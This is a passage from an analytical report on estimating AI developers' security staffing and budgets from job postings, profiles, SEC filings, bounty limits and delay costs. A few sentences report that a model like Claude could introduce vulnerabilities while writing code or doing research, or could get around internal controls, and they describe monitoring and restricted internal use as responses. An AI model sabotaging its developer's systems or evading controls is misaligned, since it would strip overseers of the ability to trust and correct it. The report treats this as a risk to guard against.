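However, even a large security team would have needed help with much of this work. Retiring a shared service means changing every program that relies on it, and the engineers who maintain those programs know best what will break. Similarly, in OpenAI's sprint, someone had to find the team responsible for each weakness before that team could fix it. Even a well-staffed security department therefore normally borrows some engineers for a large clean-up.

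A temporary surge of engineers into security work can make sense, but it doesn't reveal the size of the permanent team. Suppose a company has 100 security staff, 80 of whom are occupied with routine work. The other 20 would need 75 weeks to clear a backlog of old weaknesses that takes 1,500 person-weeks to fix. If the company lends them 150 engineers who work equally fast, the job takes about nine weeks.

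In general, clearing the backlog takes *B* / (*T* − *R* + *A*) weeks, where *B* is the backlog in person-weeks, *T* is the size of the permanent team, *R* is the number of people needed for routine work and *A* is the number of borrowed staff. With a permanent team of 200 and the same routine work, the company would have 120 people free and could clear the backlog in 12.5 weeks without borrowing anyone. Those 120 specialists would then have no backlog to work on, so a smaller team with occasional help might be better. A surge helps most when spare capacity, *T* − *R*, is small compared with the backlog. Even a team of 500 could be in that position if routine work occupied 480 of its members.

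Routine work has probably grown quickly at Anthropic. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that its software engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. If people still reviewed every change at their old speed, Anthropic would need at least eight times as many hours of review. Instead, it has made Claude the main reviewer as well as the main author, which reduces the need for staff but makes security depend more on how well Claude spots mistakes, including its own.

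A company with a small permanent security team may also be strongly committed to security. It might realise that it had hired too few security staff and move engineers across while it recruited more. Permanent security headcount should then rise in the months after the surge. If the surge was only meant to clear old problems, headcount could stay flat without any neglect. In their accounts of this work, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave its permanent security headcount from before or after the surge, so outsiders can't use those accounts to tell the two cases apart.

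Repeated surges are somewhat stronger evidence of a thin team, since a company that has cleared a backlog should not soon need to do it again. OpenAI was already preparing its next sprint by November 2026. It may have too few permanent staff to keep up, but its newer models may also be finding weaknesses that earlier ones missed. OpenAI says its first sprint began a process in which agents find and fix weaknesses every day. If that process works, later sprints should take less staff time and turn up fewer urgent problems of the kinds earlier models could find. OpenAI could let outsiders check this by publishing the number of participants, the hours they worked and the urgent problems they found after each sprint.

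## What can job postings and professional profiles show?

Outsiders can try to estimate the size of a developer's permanent security team by counting job postings and professional profiles. Postings show whom the company wants to hire, and the profiles of people who say they work there show part of its existing staff. Anyone can repeat the count a year later, or at another company, using the same definition. The main weakness is that security specialists are probably harder to find online than most of their colleagues.

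### Counting the postings

The first step is to save a dated copy of the company's careers page, because employers take postings down once they fill or cancel a job. A short program can do this for Anthropic and OpenAI. *HirePing*, a tool that tracks new AI jobs, reads their postings through the public interfaces of their recruitment systems, Greenhouse for Anthropic and Ashby for OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of both companies' postings, last updated on November 25, 2026, according to its *Leading AI companies*. Copies from an employer's own system are better than copies from a jobs board. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a survey of openings in AI safety, used employers' systems to avoid the selection bias of boards whose editors choose what to list.

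The researcher then reads each posting and decides whether the job is core, security-adjacent or neither, because searching for the word "security" isn't enough. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found one opening at OpenAI and two at Anthropic for people to sell AI to national security customers. A keyword search would probably count all three as security jobs.

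A language model can do the first sorting of job postings, but measuring security hiring requires a separate category for it. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One category combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, so the results don't show what share of the openings were in security. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* sorted 3,156 openings at 25 companies in May 2026. It reports 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI and 48 at Anthropic, but has no security category, so any openings for security engineers must be counted in other categories.

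The last step is to remove duplicates. OpenAI's September 2026 posting for an infrastructure security engineer offered remote work or a choice of three cities, and its June posting for a head of detection and response offered three cities. A site that lists each location separately would show these two postings as seven. jobswithgpt, which tracks openings at Anthropic and other companies, warns that its data may count roles twice.

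Trackers' totals for the same company differ so much that none should be used as a denominator without checking how it was compiled. gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) lists 64 openings at OpenAI and 178 at Anthropic for May 2, 2026. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* counted 195 sales jobs at OpenAI that month, or 29% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 670. Its percentages for Anthropic imply about 430. The two trackers therefore differ even on which company was advertising more jobs. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) listed 952 openings at OpenAI in July, and FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* listed 749 on August 21. That gap of about a fifth is at least as likely to come from different counting methods as from a real cut in hiring.

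### From openings to staff

Postings measure intended hiring, not existing staff. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One posting might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A team may also exist without public openings. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles* notes that OpenAI had an alignment team but wasn't publicly hiring for it. Postings also miss people who transfer internally, join through an acquisition or are recruited privately. If any of the engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026 later joined security permanently, they could have done so without a posting.

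A researcher who already has an estimate of a company's security share can still use hiring data to update it. If the company starts with *N* employees, of whom a share *s* work in security, and hires *H* more people, of whom a share *q* work in security, then, ignoring departures:

new security share = (*s* × *N* + *q* × *H*) / (*N* + *H*)

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 5% of them in security, grows to 3,000, and 10% of the new hires go into security. Its security staff grows from 50 to 250, which is 8.3% of all employees. The result always lies between the old share and the share among new hires, and the more the company grows, the closer it gets to the share among new hires. A company that has tripled in size has mostly new employees, so its recent hiring matters more than an old figure such as Anthropic's 8% from 2024.

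Departures can raise or lower the share of staff who work in security. Suppose that 200 of the original 1,000 employees leave and the company still reaches 3,000 by hiring 2,200 people, including 220 for security. If 10 of the people who left worked in security, the company has 260 security staff, or 8.7%. If 30 of them did, it has 240, or 8%.

A larger error comes from treating the share of postings as the share of hires. Jobs that take a long time to fill are overrepresented on a careers page. A company might fill 10 security jobs and 90 other jobs every month. If security jobs stay open for three months and other jobs for one, the careers page on any given day lists 30 security jobs and 90 others. Security then accounts for 25% of the postings but only 10% of the hires. Putting 25% into the formula would give 550 security staff instead of 250.

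This could well affect real counts. A former US Secret Service agent has said that OpenAI and Anthropic can't fill their insider-threat jobs, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Counting the postings that first appear during a period, instead of those open on one day, would avoid this problem. In the example, it would give 10 security postings and 90 others each month, which matches the hiring. Epoch AI's daily archive makes such a count possible for Anthropic and OpenAI.

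Counting new postings can miss hires made through evergreen postings, which a company leaves up permanently and may use to hire many people. In August 2026, FirstIn found that an OpenAI posting for an application security engineer had been open for 1.9 years. FirstIn suggests that a job open for months usually has a very high bar, poor pay or no willing candidates. But OpenAI could equally have been hiring a new engineer through the same posting every few months. The careers page wouldn't show whether the posting had led to no hires or a dozen.

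### Published security postings and pay

The most specific published count covers only job postings related to insider threats. Huxiu, citing the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic had 33 such postings in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, while OpenAI had 22, up from 9. Huxiu also reports 9 for Anthropic in an earlier year, but the year is given as 2023 in its summary and 2024 in its main text. Revelio described this kind of hiring at frontier AI companies as a recent development.

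Insider-threat postings at both companies grew about 2.4-fold, with more than a month of 2026 left. This is decent evidence that the companies want more people for this work, but it doesn't show that they gave it higher priority than other work. If all of a company's postings had also grown 2.4-fold, the share for insider threats would be unchanged. The category may also be wider than its name suggests. Huxiu counts a threat intelligence engineer at Anthropic as one of the company's two main insider-threat jobs, although that engineer would track outside hacking groups. The 33 postings could also have led to more or fewer than 33 hires.

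Postings also give pay ranges, which help convert headcount into payroll costs. The table shows some examples. The 2024 row and the rows for the two investigators and the threat intelligence engineer come from Huxiu's account.

| Job | Company | Date | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider risk investigator | OpenAI | Early 2024 | $140,000–$275,000 |
| Head of detection and response | OpenAI | June 2026 | $347,000–$490,000 |
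| Infrastructure security engineer | OpenAI | September 2026 | $266,000–$445,000 |
| Senior global security investigator | OpenAI | November 2026 | $230,400–$500,000 |
| Threat intelligence engineer | Anthropic | November 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 |

All three of OpenAI's 2026 postings offer shares on top of the listed pay, so the pay ranges understate what these employees cost. According to Huxiu, most insider-threat jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000, and heads of security at top companies can receive $1 million to $4 million including shares.

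The midpoint of OpenAI's advertised salary range for investigators rose by about 76% between 2024 and 2026, from $207,500 to $365,200. But the 2024 job required at least three years of experience, while the 2026 job was a senior one that required at least eight years and a US government security clearance. Much of the increase therefore pays for seniority. High pay is evidence that a company wants experienced people and has trouble finding them. It is weak evidence of how many people the company employs, since a company could pay this much because it wants to keep the team small.

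### Counting people from their profiles

Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn come closer than postings to measuring existing staff. The researcher searches for people who list the developer as their current employer and have a security-related title, then reads each profile and classifies the job by the same rules as the postings. On the same date, the researcher also counts everyone on the site who lists that employer, to calculate what share of them work in security.

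Companies can track their workforce far more accurately from their own records than outsiders can, since outsiders have to piece together even the list of employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. It also found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

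Security staff are probably less likely than other employees to have profiles that a search can find, which would make the security share look smaller than it is. At the company with 250 security staff out of 3,000, the true share is 8.3%. If a search finds 60% of the security staff and 90% of everyone else, the researcher will see 150 security staff among 2,625 people, or 5.7%. If all groups of employees were equally likely to have a profile, missing people wouldn't affect the share, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same proportion.

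If a search finds 150 security staff and 60% of all security staff are visible, the corrected headcount is 150 / 0.6, or 250. The visible proportion is hard to determine. Researchers who study AI workers often buy data covering the whole labour market. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used job postings and worker profiles from the data company Lightcast, which matches both to the US government's standard occupations. It cites studies from 2018 and 2021 in support of Lightcast's coverage of US labour demand, particularly for highly skilled jobs. Those studies are a good reason to trust postings data for the economy as a whole, but they don't show what fraction of security staff at a few secretive companies have a profile, so a researcher needs to estimate that fraction for each company.

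### Estimating the missing people from two lists

One way to estimate a developer's security headcount is to compare two lists of its security staff and count the names that appear on both. The first list might come from professional profiles, and the second from conference programmes, technical papers and credits on published software. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

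Suppose the first list has 120 names, the second has 100, and 60 names are on both. The first list then contains 60 of the 100 people on the second, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of the whole team, the team has 120 / 0.6 = 200 people. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the number of names on both. Together the lists contain 160 people, so the method implies that another 40 are on neither.

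This only works if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for security staff. An engineer who gives conference talks probably also keeps an up-to-date profile, while someone who investigates colleagues may avoid both. If the team actually had 300 people, 100 of whom never appear in public, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200. If each of those 100 instead had a 10% chance of being on each list, independently of the other, the lists would grow to about 130 and 110 names, with 61 in common. The estimate would then be about 234, still well below 300.

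Chance matters less, because it would usually move the estimate by no more than about 20 people in either direction if lists of this size were completely independent. Longer lists from the same kinds of sources would reduce that variation but would still miss people who avoid all of those sources.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the researcher fails to notice that 10 people appear on both lists under slightly different names, the measured overlap falls from 60 to 50 and the estimate rises to 240. The estimate is also too high when the lists cover different specialities, because a list made up mostly of software engineers will share few names with one made up mostly of guards and investigators, even if both are nearly complete. Estimating each speciality separately is safer where there are enough names.

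A list of people who protect model weights would also help a spy decide whom to bribe or impersonate. The researcher can publish the totals and the method but should keep the names private.

### Whom the profiles miss or miscount

Security staff have several reasons to hide their employer, and hiring from intelligence agencies makes this more likely. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI developers were recruiting from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. OpenAI also wanted its head of detection and response to hold a Top Secret clearance or be willing and eligible to get one. People with these backgrounds may be used to saying little about their work, so the staff best qualified to stop foreign spies could be the hardest to count.

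Old profiles cause the opposite error, because people don't always update them after changing jobs. Suppose 20 of the 120 people on the first list have left the company, and none of them is among the 60 on both lists. Removing them lowers the estimate from 200 people to 100 × 100 / 60, or about 167. Checking other sources for a newer employer would catch some of these cases. When a company is hiring quickly, profiles also miss new employees who haven't added their job yet.

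Job titles can also hide what a person does. Some AI developers use "member of technical staff" for engineers and researchers in many specialities. If 500 profiles have that title and 4% of those people work on security, a search for security titles will miss 20 security staff. Job descriptions and past employers can give clues, but someone who used to test banks' defences may now build consumer products. It therefore makes sense to report a low count that includes only people whose work is clearly security, and a high count that adds the plausible cases.

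Security headcounts may be least accurate for AI developers that are part of a larger company. Denain and Hutcheson found that Google DeepMind's postings revealed little about its sales plans because Google's sales organisation distributes its AI model, Gemini. Google can likewise use its own security staff to protect DeepMind, so a count limited to DeepMind could be far too low, while a count of all Google's security staff would be far too high. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the six companies in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, present the same problem. These counts are most useful for independent developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

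### Olson's count of safety staff

In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a "rough estimate" of how many people at leading AI companies work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) argued that spending on safety roles looked tiny next to spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news curation site, puts the estimate at roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

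According to Mentat, Olson didn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role. Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those numbers, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them. But the reports may have used a different definition from Olson's, and the companies differ so much that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

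Olson's figure doesn't show what share of staff work on security, because most safety staff work on models' behaviour or on misuse, not on keeping intruders out. The label "AI security" can also mislead. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the research organisation LawAI applies it to experts on any AI risk that threatens national security, including models that behave in unintended ways. LawAI says that companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ "hundreds of researchers" on alignment, safety and security, but doesn't give a separate number for each.

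The 3.4% isn't an upper or lower limit on the security share either. A company could employ three safety researchers and 100 people to guard its data centres and model weights, and a count of safety staff might include only the researchers.

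## How much money do developers report spending on security?

The most precise security costs that AI developers and their parent companies have published are for protecting executives. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4 million protecting two of its founders, and Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from these sums about what either company spends to protect model weights, training methods or customer data. Some of the largest burdens of security, such as delaying a new model, may never appear in a security budget.

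### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic is unusually frank about what could go wrong in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

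Anthropic warned investors about its own models as well as outside attackers. It wrote that if Claude misbehaved while writing the company's code or doing its research, it could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The company also disclosed that people had threatened its employees and tried to get confidential information "through physical or digital means", but that sentence doesn't give the number of attempts or any cost.

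Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned, so a long list is weak evidence of either good or bad security. The risk section in SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) is about 38 pages, well under half the length of Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that xAI's model weights are safer.

The filing describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and their expertise includes national security. In principle, the trust could choose directors who insist on more security spending, but that power doesn't include setting a budget.

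Anthropic also warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Damage beyond what a developer and its insurers could pay would fall on other people, which gives the developer less reason to spend money preventing it. Suppose a $20 million security measure lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer could pay for only $1 billion of the damage, the measure would save it $10 million on average, and a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

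Anthropic can afford a large security budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at $131 billion before the share sale and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, spending $500 million a year on security would use about 0.7% of revenue. Anthropic also has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, but a shortage of specialists or time probably still limits its security more than a shortage of money does.

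### The cost of guarding executives

The filing does give exact costs for personal protection. Anthropic spent $2,745,874 protecting Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and $1,293,629 protecting his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). Dina checked both sums against the filing. After a security firm studied the risks to the two founders, the board decided that they and their families needed more protection.

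| Person protected | Company that paid | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $2.75 million in 2025 | Measures such as bodyguards, home surveillance, and cars with drivers |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | $1.29 million in 2025 | Personal protection, home security and transport |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | About $22.5 million in 2025 | $8.5 million in direct costs and a $14 million allowance |
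| Elon Musk | SpaceX | $4 million, apparently in 2025 | Payments to a security company that Musk owns |

These amounts exclude private flights. According to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026), Anthropic paid another $97,055 for flights that Amodei's security programme required, and including flights would raise Meta's total to $25.1 million.

Meta paid about eight times as much for Zuckerberg's security as Anthropic paid for Dario Amodei's, but the figures aren't fully comparable because more than half of Meta's is a fixed allowance, which may not match what the protection cost. Lin cites earlier reporting by Fortune that Meta spent more on guarding Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet spent on guarding their chief executives. SpaceX's $4 million is only part of the cost of guarding Musk, because Tesla has paid the same security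 company, as *SpaceX Filing Reveals How Elon Musk’s Companies Pay Each Other* (2026) notes.

These sums are not a reliable guide to security headcount. If a bodyguard cost $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $2.75 million would pay for 11. That budget could staff two posts around the clock, with some money left for cars and cameras. But Anthropic may have bought the protection from an outside firm, in which case none of the guards would count towards its headcount.

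Anthropic will probably spend more on executive protection in 2026. It began protecting its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, this year and hasn't disclosed the cost. In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lin also cites a claim by the security firm Liferaft that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May, though Liferaft sells threat monitoring. Anthropic didn't publish its executive-protection costs for 2024, so the 2025 figures don't establish a trend.

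These are real security costs, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the budget. A developer could spend heavily on guarding its founders while leaving its training clusters exposed, or the reverse. Anthropic's filing may also contain other security figures that received less attention.

### Why these costs are public

The cost of bodyguards is public because US rules treat it as part of an executive's compensation. Item 402 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for company disclosures, covers what top executives receive, including perquisites (benefits other than pay). Companies have to disclose executives' personal security as a perquisite, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). The rule doesn't cover the cost of guarding server rooms.

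Companies dislike reporting executives' protection as a benefit, and panellists raised this at an SEC discussion of the pay rules. A chief executive who receives death threats because of the job does not benefit from bodyguards in the way others benefit from a club membership. Anthropic's board made a similar point when it described its concerns as "bona fide" and "business-related". But home security and a car with a driver have some private value, and shareholders pay for them. If the SEC fully accepted the companies' view, outsiders could lose the most precise security figures they have.

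The SEC has already proposed a less drastic change in its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published on November 13. Companies would mainly disclose the pay of the chief executive and the chief financial officer. According to Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet*, that would usually mean two people instead of five or more, and the reporting threshold for perquisites would rise from $10,000 to $150,000.

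At Anthropic, this would probably end disclosure of the cost of protecting Daniela Amodei, since she is the president. The cost of protecting Dario Amodei is far above the new threshold and would stay public, and Rao's would become public if it exceeded $150,000. The reported total could then fall, or at least cover different people, even if Anthropic protected the same people at the same cost. A researcher would therefore have to compare the same individuals from year to year.

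If the SEC adopted the proposal in 2027, companies whose financial year matches the calendar year would first have to apply it in their 2029 shareholder documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). They could choose to apply it a year earlier. A separate proposal, summarised by WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, would let newly listed companies of any size disclose much less about pay for 60 months. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it could use the lighter requirements until late 2031 if that rule extended to companies already on the market.

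### Why a parent company's spending reveals little about its AI laboratory

Among the large groups that own AI laboratories, SpaceX comes closest to separating out its laboratory's costs, because it reports on an AI unit. The unit had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). But it also includes the social network X, so even a complete security budget for the unit would combine spending to protect xAI's models with spending to protect X's user accounts.

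SpaceX disclosed the $4 million it spent on Musk's protection in a list of its dealings with Musk and his other companies. The same filing shows that xAI bought $506 million of batteries from Tesla in 2025, according to the journalist Akash Sriram. These deals are notable to investors because Musk has an interest on both sides. The list would not have included a $4 million contract with an unrelated firm to defend xAI's training cluster.

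Large technology groups sometimes announce how much they will spend on security over several years. These pledges are difficult to use in place of the missing budget figures because they can cover more than the group's own security. For example, a group might promise $20 billion over five years, an average of $4 billion a year, and each year spend $2 billion on developing security products for customers, $1 billion on training and grants for outsiders, and $1 billion on protecting its own systems. Only the last $1 billion would pay for the group's own security, and the AI laboratory's share of that would depend on how one divides it.

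If the laboratory has 5% of the group's employees, allocating the group's $1 billion of security spending by headcount gives it $50 million. If it uses 40% of the group's computing, allocating by computing gives it $400 million. Neither method is clearly right, because some security costs grow with staff numbers and others with the amount of computing. The laboratory's model weights might also warrant far more protection than either method suggests.

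A pledge also doesn't show how much of the money is new. If the group already spent $3.5 billion a year on the same things, a pledge of $4 billion a year adds only $500 million a year. To assign any of the money to the AI laboratory, an outsider would need to know the old budget, the kinds of spending that count and how the group divides shared costs. Alphabet and Microsoft are especially hard to analyse because both sell security products, so they can describe the same engineers as a cost of protecting themselves or as an investment in a business.

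### Small payments, and who benefits from them

Independent developers have also published some much smaller sums. Since March 2025, OpenAI has offered up to $100,000 for reporting a serious flaw, but this is a limit on one payment, not a budget. Twenty rewards at the maximum would cost $2 million, less than Anthropic spent on guarding its chief executive. Calculating a year's spending would require the number of rewards and their average size. A high total could mean either that the company pays generously or that its systems have many flaws.

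It would be almost impossible to work out how much of OpenAI's spending on research grants protects OpenAI itself. If the grants averaged $50,000 each, an invented figure, the 28 outside projects it had funded by then would have cost $1.4 million. But cybersecurity research can help every company that reads it, including OpenAI's competitors, and it protects OpenAI only when OpenAI uses it on its own systems.

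The same question of who benefits applies to revenue that developers give up. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to around 40 organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic lost whatever other customers would have paid during that time. That lost revenue was mainly a cost of protecting other people's software from hackers who might have used Mythos. Limiting access did little to stop anyone stealing the model, except that fewer accounts meant fewer opportunities to copy its behaviour by asking it questions.

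Money spent on safeguards, free access for defenders and public research should therefore be counted separately from security spending. This doesn't imply that protecting the developer is more important. If a company spent $100 million on preventing misuse and $10 million on its own defences, the $100 million might do a great deal of good, but only the $10 million would help defend the company against a foreign intelligence service.

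### Costs outside the security budget

Security can also take up a developer's time and computing power and reduce its sales. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes told investors to expect failures by AI agents to show up as "higher security costs" and "slower deployments", among other things. Higher security costs would increase spending, but slower deployments reduce income, and a company's accounts don't record sales it might have made.

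Similarly, when Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, it paid the salaries it would have paid anyway, but customers got some new features later or not at all.

Monitoring AI models requires paying for computing power, which a company may not record as security spending. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $100 million worth of training would cost about $20 million, enough to employ 40 engineers at $500,000 each. Only part of the $20 million would count as security, but a developer with a modest security payroll could be spending more on computing power to monitor its models than on security staff.

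Delay may be the largest of these hidden costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) described this as a delay to a model's release, but the pause on releases was a separate measure. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

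The pause in releases mainly protects the public from misuse. The limit on employees' use also protects Anthropic, since a model inside the company could damage its systems or get around its controls. The training delay partly protects both, so attributing all six weeks to security would overstate what Anthropic gave up for it.

Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly" but gave no figure. A rough estimate can start from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. Anthropic doesn't lose all of this, because it can keep selling its existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay postpones about $780 million of sales. At the 11% adjusted operating margin Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic, those sales would bring in about $85 million of profit, which is 21 times what the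 company spent on guarding the Amodeis in 2025.

In general, the profit postponed is *R* × *w* × *g* × *m*, where *R* is weekly revenue, *w* is the number of weeks, *g* is the proportion by which the new model would raise revenue and *m* is the profit margin. The 10% is a guess, and doubling it would double the answer. The true cost would be higher if customers left permanently for a competitor, and lower if Anthropic could make up some of the time later or use the idle computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

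The delay is relevant to a disagreement about how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice. Amodei wrote that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock-market filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The filing's audience may explain part of the difference, since investors don't usually want to hear that a company will turn down profits.

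Anthropic then delayed its training run unilaterally, which counts against Mowshowitz's prediction but doesn't completely refute it. Six weeks is short, and Johnson reported that Amodei had also suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors overtook it. A longer delay while OpenAI and Google carried on would be much stronger evidence, because Anthropic would lose more customers to better models each week.

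A costly delay doesn't show that a developer has spent enough on security, because it may have been caused by spending too little earlier. If an extra $50 million for security staff and equipment would have prevented an $85 million delay, the company would have saved $35 million by spending it in time. But more money can't prevent some delays, such as those needed to test a new kind of safeguard on a model that nobody has studied before. To tell these cases apart, investors would need to know what work Anthropic finished during the six weeks and whether more staff could have finished it sooner.

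## What do safety frameworks and disclosure laws reveal about resources?

Most promises in safety frameworks concern controls, such as limits on who can open model weight files, and outsiders have to guess how many people those controls need. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of employees to do security and security-adjacent work, and it reported that month that it had reached 5.2%. The company removed the estimate when it rewrote the framework in 2026.

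### From promised controls to people

Every control needs people to build it, run it and check that it works, but the amount of work varies widely. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls. Maintaining 100 controls would occupy 10 people if each control took a tenth of one person's time, and 50 people if each took half.

One of these controls requires an employee who needs access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. Suppose a company handles 200 such requests a day, and each takes the second person five minutes. The approvals would take about 17 hours a day, or two full-time jobs. But if 200 researchers approve one another's requests, each spends five minutes a day on approvals and security headcount doesn't change.

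Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them over that connection. A low limit gives defenders more time to notice a theft, so it can partly replace staff who would otherwise have to react within minutes. Setting the limit takes a lot of work, though, because engineers must first find out which legitimate programs send data out. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough to make theft very difficult only "over time".

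Some security promises require ongoing staff work. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the controls it was planning in October 2024. The security team would review changes to infrastructure, staff would manually monitor access to the weights, and specialists would sweep the premises for surveillance devices. The company also planned an in-house team with expertise in advanced attackers, insider risk and incident response, but didn't say how large it would be. Reviewing infrastructure changes takes more time as engineers make more of them, so keeping the same promise can require a larger team every year unless software takes over part of the work.

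### The expectation of 5–10%

Anthropic's framework groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the third level, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under "Resourcing", the company expected ASL-3 security to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security ...".

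The sentence most likely dates from version 2.0 in October 2024. According to Anthropic, version 2.1 only clarified which dangerous capabilities would require stronger protections, and version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed only a footnote about insiders. Five months before version 2.0, Anthropic had said that around 8% of its employees were working in security-adjacent areas, so it may have based the range partly on its own staffing.

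Anthropic presented the range as a forecast of what meeting the standard would require. Missing the range would not automatically have meant failing the standard, which was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic said that if it failed the standard, it would restrict both the release of models and further training.

The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state campaigns. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The 5–10% is therefore an estimate of the staff needed to stop attackers near the middle of RAND's scale, and stopping a leading intelligence service would presumably take more staff.

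Version 2.2 also loosened the standard in the same month that Anthropic announced it was meeting it. The revised footnote excluded all insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing safeguards than from theft. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one insider who stole and published the weights could also give many people an unguarded model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered a version of this scenario and judged it unlikely.

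### The 5.2% figure

In its May 2025 report on the new protections, Anthropic wrote that 5.2% of its employees "work on security and security-adjacent roles". This figure is a year newer and more precise than the 8% figure. It is closest to extended headcount, so the share of core security staff was probably below 5.2%, unless Anthropic left out some people who count as core staff, such as guards.

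The same report is inconsistent about what the 5.2% covers. Its main text counts security-adjacent roles, while a summary table says security "is staffed at 5.2% of total employees". Someone who read only the table could easily mistake the figure for the security team's share of the company.

Anthropic predicted in 2024 that the proportion of its staff working on security would grow, but the published figure fell from 8% to 5.2%. If both figures used the same definition, the number of security staff shrank only if the company grew by less than about 54% between the two dates. If the company doubled, it had 30% more security staff, and if it tripled, almost twice as many. The definition may also have changed, since the 2024 figure covered people working in certain "areas" and the 2025 figure covered "roles". An engineer who spent a few months helping to rebuild research tools might have been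 counted in 2024 but not in 2025.

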